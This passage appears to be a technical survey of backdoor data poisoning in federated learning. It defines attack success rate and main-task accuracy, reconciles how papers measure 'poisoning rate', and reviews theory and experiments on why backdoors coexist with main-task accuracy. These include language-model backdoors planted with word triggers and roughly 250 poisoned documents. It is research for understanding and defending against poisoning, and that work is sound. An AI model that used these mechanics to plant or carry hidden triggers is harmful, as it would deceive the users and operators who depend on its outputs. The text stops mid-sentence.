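# Poisoning rate and the trade-off between backdoor success and main-task accuracy in federated learning

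## Federated learning, backdoors and the quantities being compared

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and never pool. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the copies into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because typed messages and private photographs are useful for training word predictors and image classifiers, but their owners have reasons not to upload them.

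The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check them. Some clients may hold examples that an attacker has altered, and a shared model that learns from them can acquire a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen output, and the main-task accuracy (MTA) is how accurately the model performs its intended task. Both depend on the amount of poisoned data used in training. Researchers measure this amount in at least four ways, which causes the most confusion when comparing studies.

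### One round of FedAvg

The standard merging rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, written $w$. Suppose there are $K$ clients and client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples. Round $t$ runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each one the current model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client cuts its data into small batches. For every batch $b$ it computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ (a measure of the model's error on that batch) and moves the parameters a small step against it: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
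3. The client goes through its data a fixed number of times, called local epochs, and sends the resulting model $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the amount of data behind it:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

If three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return the values 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 for some parameter, the new shared value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4. The weights follow from McMahan and colleagues' goal of minimising the average loss over all clients' examples. That average equals the sum of the clients' own average losses, weighted by each client's share of the data. So FedAvg aims, roughly, at the model that central training on the pooled data would have produced.

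Some studies don't use these weights. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, count every client equally so that a malicious client cannot gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, a paper on a defence of that name, also use the plain average. With or without the weights, averaging dilutes each client's contribution to the shared model.

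### From a relabelled example to a backdoor

The attacker adds a trigger $\tau$ to a training picture $x$ and replaces its correct label $y$ with a target label $y^*$. In the notation of *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the clean pair $(x, y)$ becomes $(x \oplus \tau, y^*)$. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a photograph of a plane gets a small pattern in its top-left corner and the label "horse". The photograph comes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

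The client's data still contain unmarked planes labelled "plane", and only the pattern distinguishes the doctored planes from these. Ordinary training therefore strengthens the connection from the pattern to "horse" and leaves the classification of unmarked planes mostly unchanged. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, mixed correctly labelled images into every poisoned batch for this reason.

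A trigger can be a feature that occurs naturally in the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also taught an image classifier to label green cars as birds, using photographs of real green cars. They call this a semantic backdoor, and it can activate without anyone modifying the input. In text, the trigger can be a single word. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, fine-tuned language models on question-answering data in which the adverb "Firstly" served as the trigger.

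Backdoors also differ in reach. Syros and colleagues poison one victim class, so their trigger is meant to work only on planes. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) use ten classes of sketches from the drawing game Quick, Draw! and a 32-pixel pattern meant to make the model label any sketch a "donut". Their backdoor covers nine classes instead of one, so equal success rates in the two studies would not mean the backdoors were equally broad.

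### Sabotage, label flipping and tampered updates

A backdoor attacker wants the shared model to keep performing well on its main task, since operators who notice a fall in MTA may look for the cause. Other attackers aim to lower MTA. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, call their attacks Byzantine; other common names are "untargeted poisoning" and "availability attack". The trade-off between ASR and MTA therefore concerns backdoor attacks, and experiments on Byzantine attacks do not measure it.

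Label flipping is an intermediate case. Perifanis and Pavlidis had malicious clients relabel all their circles as donuts, with no trigger. The attack has a specific target, but it succeeds by making the model misread ordinary circles, so each misread circle counts towards the ASR and against the MTA. With a trigger, the two scores come from different inputs and can move separately. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows how far they can separate in ordinary central training. Its backdoors worked on 96.7% to 100% of triggered inputs. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the largest loss on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points. These results show what a backdoor can do when averaging across clients does not dilute it.

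An attacker can alter either the data on which a client trains or the update that the client sends. Altering the data requires no control over the client's software. In the scenario of Zhao and colleagues, every client is honest and follows the protocol, but some public or crowd-sourced text that the clients trusted is poisoned. The term "poisoned client" includes clients that unknowingly train on such data, because it describes the data and not what the client knows. In the scenario of Perifanis and Pavlidis, malicious clients deliberately alter their data but then train and report as instructed.

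Tampering with the update is far more powerful than poisoning the data alone. In model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, a malicious client enlarges its update so that the poisoned model survives the averaging. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients reached the same backdoor accuracy this way as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. The number of poisoned examples can't explain that gap, so the share of poisoned data is a usable measure of attack strength only when clients send the updates that their training produced.

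### The two scores and their controls

Let $f(x; w)$ be the model's output on input $x$. Let $T$ be a set of test inputs that the backdoor is supposed to affect and whose true label is not the target $y^*$. Let $D$ be the clean test set. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in T : f(x \oplus \tau; w) = y^*\}|}{|T|}, \qquad \mathrm{MTA} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x; w) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

Excluding the target class prevents correct classifications from being counted as backdoor successes. Perifanis and Pavlidis had 5,000 test sketches, 500 of them donuts, and computed the backdoor's ASR on the other 4,500. If they had included the donuts, a model with no backdoor would have scored around 10% by classifying them correctly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report such a case. When they tried to implant a pixel-pattern backdoor by data poisoning alone, the attack failed completely, but the measured backdoor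 accuracy stayed at 10% because a tenth of the images were birds, the target class.

An unpoisoned model misclassifies some inputs as the target label, even when inputs from the target class are excluded. The frequency of these errors is the background rate. It has to be measured on triggered inputs, because the trigger pattern covers part of the picture and can cause errors by itself. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured a background rate of 0.42%, or 19 sketches out of 4,500. With one malicious client in ten, the ASR was 0.73%, or 33 sketches, so the poison accounts for only about 14 of them, less than half. Subtracting the background rate makes little difference at an ASR of 55%, but it matters a good deal at the low end, where one looks for the smallest amount of poison that has any effect.

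MTA needs a different control: a run with the same clients, data split, training settings, number of rounds and server rule, but no poison. The cost of the attack is then

$$\Delta\mathrm{MTA} = \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{clean run}} - \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{poisoned run}}$$

Chen and colleagues measure this difference at the same round of both runs. Results from Syros and colleagues show why both runs should also use the same defence. On CIFAR-10, their defended model had an MTA of 76.05% with poisoned clients and 76.07% with no attack, while an undefended model with no attack reached 87.56%. Comparing the poisoned, defended model with the undefended one would attribute the 11.5-point gap to the poison, when almost all of it came from the defence.

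Comparing against a matched run does not remove random variation. In the same experiments, another defence, FLIP, scored 81.25% without an attack and 83.09% with one. Poison is unlikely to have improved the model, so the 1.84-point difference is presumably variation between runs. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once. They report losses of 0.30 points with 30% malicious clients and 0.54 points with 50%, and describe both as close to the resolution of a single run. Scores also jump from round to round, so Chen and colleagues average them over the last tenth of training.

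A third problem is that MTA is itself an average over classes. If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the test set and the model gets a fraction $a_c$ of it right, then

$$\mathrm{MTA} = \sum_c \pi_c\, a_c$$

A loss of accuracy within one class therefore lowers overall accuracy only in proportion to that class's share of the test set. When three of the ten clients in the sketch experiment relabelled their circles, the model misclassified 12.6% of circles as donuts, against 0.6% in the control run, while overall accuracy fell 1.14 points, from 97.62% to 96.48%. When all ten clients relabelled their circles, the model misclassified 97.8% of them, yet overall accuracy was still 87.92%. In a test set with 100 equal classes, losing all accuracy on one class would lower the total by one point, which is less than the unexplained gap between the two FLIP runs. A small change in MTA is good evidence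 that the model as a whole still works but poor evidence about any one class, so for a backdoor aimed at planes, accuracy on clean planes is worth reporting separately.

### Local rate, client share and pooled share

Three quantities describe the amount of poisoned data, and most arguments about "the poisoning rate" come from running them together.

The local poisoning rate, $r$, is the share of one client's training examples that carry poison. The poisoned-client share, $m$, is the share of all clients that hold any such examples. The pooled poisoned share, $s$, is what one would find by heaping all the clients' examples together and counting. Client $k$ contributes $r_k n_k$ poisoned examples, so with $n$ examples in total

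$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k n_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, r_k$$

The sum runs over all clients, and clean clients have $r_k = 0$. If every client holds the same amount of data, each weight $n_k/n$ is $1/K$. If, in addition, the $mK$ poisoned clients all poison at the same rate $r$, the sum collapses to

$$s = mK \cdot \frac{1}{K} \cdot r = m\,r$$

Suppose 100 clients hold 500 examples each, and 20 of them poison 5% of their data. Each of the 20 has 25 poisoned examples, for a total of 500 out of 50,000, so $s$ = 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. Five clients poisoning 20% of their data would give the same $s$, as would all 100 clients poisoning 1% each. Experiments are needed to determine whether these arrangements also give the same ASR.

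Real client datasets are seldom equal in size, which makes the shortcut $mr$ inexact. Perifanis and Pavlidis had each malicious client apply the trigger to 20% of its sketches. With three malicious clients out of ten, the shortcut gives $s$ = 6%. Those three held 34.3% of the data, so the true figure was 6.8%, or 843 sketches out of 12,310. The error is modest here, but it grows with the spread in client sizes. Under FedAvg, a client's weight in the average is its share of the data, so $s$ reflects the influence of the poisoned data. If the server instead weights clients equally, those three clients get 30% of the weight, and the shortcut's 6% is a better measure of that influence.

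The value of $s$ also does not indicate which examples are poisoned. In the label-flipping run with the same three clients, the 888 relabelled circles were about 7% of all the training data but 64.3% of all the circles. For an attack on one class, the poisoned share of that class is much closer to the level of poisoning in the data from which the model learns the class.

### What papers mean by "poisoning rate"

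Syros and colleagues define their data poisoning rate as the ratio of poisoned samples to clean ones. If that ratio is $q$, the local rate is $r = q/(1+q)$. The difference is small at the levels they tested, since their highest setting, 5%, becomes 4.8%. The restriction to one victim class matters more, because on a client with equal numbers of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a 5% rate means about half as many poisoned planes as clean ones. Rieger and colleagues also use a ratio of malicious to benign samples, along with a "poisoned model rate", the share of poisoned models among those submitted in one round. Random selection can make that share differ from $m$.

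Other researchers measure the poisoning rate per batch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images into each training batch of 64, or 31%, and *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, uses the same proportion. The share of distinct backdoor images in the client's data can be much lower. For the green-car backdoor, the attacker had 27 suitable photographs and 640 ordinary ones, so backdoor images made up 4% of its collection. With ten batches per epoch and 20 backdoor images in each, each green-car photograph appeared about seven times per epoch. Because of this repetition, $r$ could mean either 4% or 31%, a difference of almost eight times, and the batch proportion is the one that affects the gradient.

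Chen and colleagues vary a "poison ratio" from 1% to 10% in their test framework, TFLlib, but don't explicitly define it. It is very probably the share of malicious clients, because their threat model allows for 1% to 10% malicious clients and the appendix lists a "local poison fraction" as a separate setting, without giving its value. They also describe a higher ratio as a larger budget for the attacker. If so, the ratio is $m$, and the published settings don't determine $s$, except that it cannot exceed $m$.

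Zhao and colleagues use "poison ratio" for the share of training examples that are poisoned and $\rho$ for the share of clients affected. In their main experiments they spread the poison evenly over all clients, so $r$ and $s$ are equal. When they vary $\rho$ at a fixed ratio of 10%, it is not entirely clear whether the 10% applies to each affected client's data or to the pooled data of all clients. A heading describes the ratio as "per client", which favours the first reading. On that reading, $s$ is $\rho$ times 10%.

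The table converts each usage. Except for Perifanis and Pavlidis, who published the counts, the examples assume clients with equal amounts of data.

| Source | Quantity reported | Conversion | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | Malicious share of clients | $m$ | $m$ = 30%, $r$ = 20%: $s$ = 6.8% |
| Syros and colleagues | Poisoned ÷ clean examples, one victim class | $r = q/(1+q)$ | $q$ = 5%, $m$ = 20%: $s$ ≈ 0.95% |
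| Rieger and colleagues | Malicious ÷ benign examples | $r = q/(1+q)$ | $q$ = 25%: $r$ = 20% |
| *BackFed* | Poisoned examples per batch | $r$, as seen in training | 20 of 64, $m$ = 10%: $s$ ≈ 3.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | "Poison ratio", apparently of clients | $m$ | $m$ = 10%: $s$ unknown, at most 10% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of training examples | $r$; also $s$ if all clients are alike | 10% at every client: $s$ = 10% |

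The differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. In Zhao and colleagues' paper, 10% means that one training example in ten is poisoned. The same figure in Chen and colleagues' paper could mean one in a hundred or fewer, depending on a local rate that they do not give. Syros and colleagues' lowest setting, a rate of 1.25% with a fifth of the clients malicious, poisons about 0.25% of the pooled data, or one example in 400.

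## Why one model can learn both tasks, and when they compete

A client that trains on partly poisoned data minimises a single loss over all its examples. If it holds $n$ examples, $rn$ of them poisoned, sorting the sum into clean and poisoned examples gives

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) = (1-r)\,L_{\text{main}}(w) + r\,L_{\text{bd}}(w)$$

Here $L_{\text{main}}$ is the average loss on the clean examples and $L_{\text{bd}}$ is the average loss on the poisoned ones. The overall gradient mixes the gradients of these two losses in the same proportions. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) split the training objective of a backdoored language model this way in *On the Privacy of LLMs*. They fine-tuned on 400 clean and 400 poisoned instructions, so $r$ was 50%.

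The main task need not lose accuracy when the backdoor gains it, because the weights that add up to 1 in the formula apply to the losses, not to the accuracies. Suppose some setting of the parameters minimises both losses at once. That setting also minimises $L$ for every $r$ between 0 and 1. Any other minimiser of $L$ must minimise both losses too, because the mixture can reach its lowest value only if each part does. In that case $r$ has no effect on how good the best model is at either task, but it can still affect how fast training approaches that model and how much the model learns from a limited number of examples.

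When $r$ is small, increasing it also changes the weight on the backdoor loss by a much larger proportion than the weight on the main loss. Raising $r$ from 1% to 2% doubles the backdoor weight but lowers the main weight only from 0.99 to 0.98. So even where the tasks conflict, one would expect a little poison to raise the ASR well before it lowers the MTA.

### Where competition comes from

Three different effects can cause the trade-off between backdoor success and main-task accuracy. The model may have too few parameters to represent both behaviours. The training data may give different labels to inputs that the model cannot distinguish. Or the poisoned examples may have replaced clean ones, leaving less data from which to learn the main task. The common explanation, that more poison moves the model's capacity from the main task to the backdoor, does not distinguish between these effects.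 A larger model would help with a shortage of parameters, but it still could not predict two different labels for the same input.

To isolate the conflict between labels in a toy example, suppose a client relabels some of its planes as "horse" without adding a trigger, so that poisoned and clean planes look identical. Let $q$ be the poisoned share of the planes. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best output for such a picture gives "horse" a probability of $q$ and "plane" a probability of $1-q$, and the classifier chooses the larger. With 40 of 100 planes relabelled, it always predicts "plane", so it classifies every clean plane correctly and the attack never succeeds. With 60 relabelled, it always predicts "horse", so it misclassifies every clean plane and the attack always succeeds. The accuracy on planes and the attack's success rate always add up to 100%. The prediction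 flips when half the planes are poisoned, which is only 5% of all examples in a dataset with ten equal classes.

Suppose some images carry a trigger pattern. Let $x$ be +1 for a plane and −1 for a horse, and let $z$ be 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it is not. A classifier can satisfy both tasks by computing $x - 2z$ and outputting "plane" when the result is positive. An unmarked plane scores 1, an unmarked horse −1, a marked plane −1 and a marked horse −3. This works whether 1% or 90% of the planes carry the pattern, and it requires only one additional weight.

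Even with a visible trigger, the two tasks conflict if other clients hold inputs with the same feature and label them correctly. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested this in simulated federated learning. In one of its five tasks, the backdoor made an image classifier label planes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks. The attack was strongest when only the attacker held such photographs. In all five tasks, it weakened as honest clients received more of the special examples with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. The airline's colours were as visible as before, but clients now gave planes in those colours conflicting labels.

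The loss of clean examples is easier to bound. If a client's dataset has a fixed size $n$, poisoning a fraction $r$ of it leaves $(1-r)n$ clean examples, and the damage depends on how much the lost examples would have improved the model. If the attacker adds poisoned examples instead of replacing clean ones, all the clean examples remain but have less weight in the average.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares triggered poison with random label flipping at equal rates, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of losing clean examples from the effect of contradictory labels. Either attack at 20% spoils a fifth of the 8,000 training images. For logistic regression on MNIST, label flipping reduced accuracy by 7.05 points and the triggered poison reduced it by 0.25 points, or five of the 2,000 test images. Losing a fifth of the clean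 examples therefore did almost no harm, and the contradictory labels account for nearly all of the damage. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the flipped labels were spread over nine wrong classes and the triggered images all received the same one. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point under either attack. The toy example would suggest this result for a good learner, because when 20% of labels are wrong at random, the correct label still has a clear majority among similar images. The linear models were apparently less able to use that majority.

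### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a precise meaning to the idea that a model has room for a backdoor. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers that the learner can produce and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of clean inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

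$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

The second condition matters most here. It requires perfect agreement with the correct classifier on clean data, so the definition counts only what the model can memorise without losing any main-task accuracy. A backdoor that fits within this spare capacity does not reduce that accuracy.

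The capacity of a linear classifier can be large or zero. If the inputs have $d$ coordinates but clean data vary in only $s$ independent directions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. For 784-pixel pictures that vary in only 700 directions, it would be at least 84. For example, if a pixel is black in every clean picture, its weight never affects a clean prediction, so training can set that weight to whatever the poisoned examples require. But if clean data fill a solid convex region, the capacity of a linear classifier is zero, because any movement of its boundary misclassifies some clean inputs. More flexible classifiers can have nonzero capacity even when clean data occupy the whole space. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, which measures flexibility as the largest number of points that the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way.

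Manoj and Blum prove that non-zero capacity is both sufficient and necessary for a backdoor, under several assumptions. There are two labels, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect classifier, the trigger does not change an input's true label, and the learner returns a classifier with the fewest possible training errors. The relevant capacity counts only sets of inputs that an available trigger can produce. If it is at least one, the attacker can achieve a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, using a number of poisoned examples on the order of

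$$m \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

If the capacity is zero, no attack meets their definition of success.

However many clean examples the learner has, $m$ poisoned examples are enough, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models, well outside the theorem's assumptions. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

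The theorems do not give the two scores as a function of the poisoning rate. Memorization capacity is a property of the learning problem and does not change with $r$, and the formula for $m$ leaves out a constant factor. An attack also counts as successful only if some classifier fits all the clean and poisoned training examples without error. An attack that reached an ASR of 50% and lowered MTA by five points would not qualify. Zero capacity therefore does not rule out such partial successes, which are where a trade-off would appear.

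### Bounds on the two errors

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bring the rate in explicitly. In their model each training example has a probability $r$ of being poisoned. Poisoning shifts the input by a fixed trigger vector $\eta$ and sets its label to the target. They measure three average errors, called risks: $R_{\text{clean}}$ on clean inputs, $R_{\text{bd}}$ on triggered inputs, and $R_{\text{mix}}$ on new data containing the same mixture as the training set. If the loss is the absolute error in the predicted probability and the trigger is long enough, their upper bounds simplify to

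$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C H}{1-r}, \qquad R_{\text{bd}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C H}{r}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The divisors follow from the mixed objective. Clean inputs make up a share $1-r$ of the mixture, so a given total error can hide at most $1/(1-r)$ times as much error on them. The term $H$ corrects for regions where clean and triggered inputs overlap and the best answer for the mixture is wrong for one of the two. It is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction.

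At a poisoning rate of 1%, the multiplier is 1.01 for the clean error and 100 for the backdoor error. At 10% the multipliers are 1.11 and 10, and at 50% both are 2. A small poisoning rate therefore strongly protects clean performance but gives almost no assurance that the backdoor works.

The lower bounds show that part of the conflict is real:

$$R_{\text{clean}} \ge C_1\, r\, G - C_2 R_{\text{mix}}, \qquad R_{\text{bd}} \ge C_1 (1-r)\, G - C_2 R_{\text{mix}}$$

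Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $G$ is the density of clean, non-target inputs about one trigger length from the centre of their class. With plenty of training data, $R_{\text{mix}}$ becomes small for many standard learning methods. Raising $r$ then raises the floor under the clean error and lowers the floor under the backdoor error. But both floors are proportional to $G$, which shrinks as the trigger moves inputs further from the clean data. The conflict between the two tasks therefore varies in degree, instead of being all-or-nothing as in the toy example.

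Their experiments with a small square patch fit this account, because making the patch brighter raised both clean accuracy and backdoor accuracy. On MNIST, increasing the patch's pixel value from 3 to 30 (out of 255) raised clean accuracy from 89% to 99% and backdoor accuracy from 91% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, going from 15 to 30 raised clean accuracy from 90% to 93% and backdoor accuracy from 87% to 99%.

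How long the trigger must be depends on the clean data. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution with some variation in every direction, the trigger has to grow roughly as $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for both risks to fall as fast as those of a clean model. This is because the clean model improves with more data, so a fixed amount of overlap would eventually dominate the error. If clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length along that direction is enough, much as with the black pixel. These results assume that $r$ stays fixed as the dataset grows. Wang, Kundu and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed if $r$ shrinks towards zero, and suspect that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

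Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study small shares in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes of equal size form Gaussian clouds, and the attacker adds a trigger to a share $\pi$ of one class and relabels those examples. The pooled share is therefore $\pi/2$. Let $S$ be the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them, in units of the noise, and let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function. Then

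$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi(S) + O(\pi^2)$$

When $\pi$ is small, the ASR rises in proportion to $\pi$, but the MTA has no term proportional to $\pi$. The poison shifts the decision boundary, which lowers accuracy on one class and raises it equally on the other, so the two changes cancel in the average. The MTA in this model can therefore stay flat even when one class loses accuracy.

For a linear classifier and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, they also obtain the ASR in the limit of a small share and a strong trigger:

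$$\mathrm{ASR} \to \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right), \qquad e = \pi A^2$$

where $A$ is the distance by which the trigger displaces an input, again in units of the noise. Take $S = 2$, which corresponds to a clean accuracy of 97.7%, and $A = 10$. Poisoning 1% of the class gives an ASR of about 31%, and poisoning 4% gives about 84%. Doubling the trigger's strength at 1% would have the same effect as quadrupling the share.

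An attacker who poisons a smaller share of examples needs a stronger trigger, but the increase is smaller if the model can learn new features. When Seddik and Seddik add one quadratic feature aligned with the trigger, the controlling quantity becomes $\pi A^4$. To poison a hundredth as many examples, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the feature-learning model. Similarly, in their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, neural networks that learned their own features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every share they tested. The conditions that make a network good at its main task may therefore also allow a backdoor to succeed with a weaker trigger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two tasks simply compete for capacity.

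A different kind of attack leaves all labels correct. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{4-2a}{1-a} \times \text{training error} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

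where $N$ is the number of training examples, $a$ is the poisoned share of the target class, and the training error includes the poisoned examples. The factor is about 4.02 at $a = 0.01$, 4.22 at $a = 0.1$ and 6 at $a = 0.5$. With ten equal classes, the last of these means that 5% of all examples are poisoned.

The factor is already 4 with no poison, so most of it comes from the method of proof. Because this is an upper bound, a network with a training error of 1% could have a clean error of up to about 4% at $a = 0.1$, plus the remainder term, but its actual error may be far lower. The bound is useful mainly for its shape, which is nearly flat when $a$ is small and steep only as $a$ approaches 1. For the backdoor error, Yu and colleagues obtain a bound proportional to $1/a$, provided the trigger meets certain conditions. The bounds of Wang, Kundu and colleagues show the same asymmetry.

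### Experiments on model size

If the two tasks compete for capacity, small models should have the most trouble learning both. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested this in 2020 by planting the same backdoors in federated models of different sizes. They varied the width of an image network, VGG-9, and varied the internal dimension of a tweet sentiment classifier from 25 to 200. The text model was easy to backdoor at dimensions of 100 and above and harder below that. The wider image network was also easier to backdoor than the narrow one. A defender can therefore hinder a backdoor by limiting capacity, but shrinking the models also lowered their main-task accuracy.

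The effect is hard to find in larger image models. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports results without a defense for three sizes of one network family on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 92.35%, 93.22% and 93.07% for the 18-, 34- and 50-layer versions, and the ASR was 88.93%, 87.69% and 92.32%, so neither score shows a clear trend with size. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested models trained to imitate a larger one, and the ASR was still high in the smallest of them.

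Results for language models are mixed. Makhlouf and colleagues compared TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, with LLaMA2, which has 7 billion. The larger model had a slightly higher ASR, 89.47% against 85.7%, and a much lower clean score, 84.2% against 98.7%. They interpret this as a possible trade-off that grows with model size, the opposite of what a shortage of capacity would produce. But the clean score was the rate at which the model refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so it measures leakage of the backdoor more than ability at ordinary tasks. Two models are also too few to establish a trend, and the researchers call for more comparisons.

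*ToxScreen* (2026) covers a wider range, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found no consistent pattern across sizes. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly in the models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and strongly at 7, 12 and 70 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time, but that model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that made models comply with requests they would normally refuse. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the output worked at four sizes and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Size cannot explain these reversals, and the particular model and the behaviour being taught evidently matter more.

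Souly and colleagues' experiments are the most informative about model size because they also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount of text. For a given number of poisoned documents, the backdoor was about equally effective across model sizes and amounts of clean data. In separate tests with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, the models kept to English when the trigger was absent. Together, the studies suggest that capacity limits backdoors in very small networks but seldom does so in the sizes people now use.

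### From one dataset to many clients

Apart from the tests in *Attack of the Tails*, all of this theory and evidence concerns a single learner with a single dataset. The argument about what a model can represent also applies to federated learning, because the shared model has the same architecture as the clients' models. Any parameters that produce both behaviours in central training would produce both in the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues confirmed this in practice by using model replacement to install models that performed both tasks.

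The assurance that training will find such parameters does not carry over to federated learning. The learner in Manoj and Blum's theorems fits every poisoned example, however many clean examples there are. A FedAvg server only averages client models, and most of those clients may never have seen the trigger. A poisoned client can reduce its own backdoor loss to zero in a round and still have little effect on the averaged model. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that a fixed number of poisoned examples will remain sufficient as more clean clients join.

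Another difficulty is that the statistical bounds assume poison falls at random on examples from one distribution. In a federation, it is concentrated in particular clients, whose clean data may differ from everyone else's, so it is unclear which rate to use in the formulas. In the earlier example with 20 poisoned clients out of 100, the multiplier on the backdoor error, $1/r$, is 20 with the local rate of 5% and 100 with the pooled share of 1%.

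The pooled share is the right choice in the special case where every client takes part and makes a single gradient step on all its data. The weighted average of their steps then equals one step on the pooled loss, with weights $1-s$ and $s$ on the two tasks. In ordinary FedAvg, clients take many steps between averages, so each poisoned client moves towards the minimum of its own mixture of the two losses while the clean clients move towards theirs. The average of the resulting models may not minimise any mixture of the two losses.

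## How averaging turns local poisoning into a global dose

The pooled share governs a round in which every client takes part and makes one gradient step on all its data, and a short derivation shows why. Client $k$ has a mean gradient $g_{\text{main}}^k$ on its clean examples and $g_{\text{bd}}^k$ on its poisoned ones, so it returns

$$w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta\left[(1-r_k)\,g_{\text{main}}^k + r_k\,g_{\text{bd}}^k\right]$$

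FedAvg multiplies each of these models by $n_k/n$ and adds them up. The weights on the backdoor gradients sum to $\sum_k (n_k/n)\,r_k$, which is the pooled share $s$, and the weights on the clean gradients sum to $1-s$. If the clean gradients are similar at all clients, and the backdoor gradients are too, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} \approx w_t - \eta\left[(1-s)\,g_{\text{main}} + s\,g_{\text{bd}}\right]$$

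The local rate and the client share now affect the step only through $s$, so the three arrangements with $s = 1\%$ from the earlier example (5, 20 or 100 poisoned clients) produce the same step.

The formula is exact even for dissimilar clients if $g_{\text{main}}$ and $g_{\text{bd}}$ are averages over all the clean and all the poisoned examples in the federation. But moving the poison to another client then changes which examples enter each average, so $s$ alone no longer determines the result. Perifanis and Pavlidis use the same identity to show that a curious server can recover the mean gradient of all the participants' pooled data from the change in the shared model.

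### Why a small dose can be enough

At $s = 2\%$, the main gradient has weight 0.98 and the backdoor gradient 0.02. If the two point in exactly opposite directions, the backdoor gradient must be 49 times as large as the main one to balance it. This protection depends on the tasks being opposed and the gradients being similar in size, and often neither is true.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two gradients. One small step changes the backdoor loss by approximately

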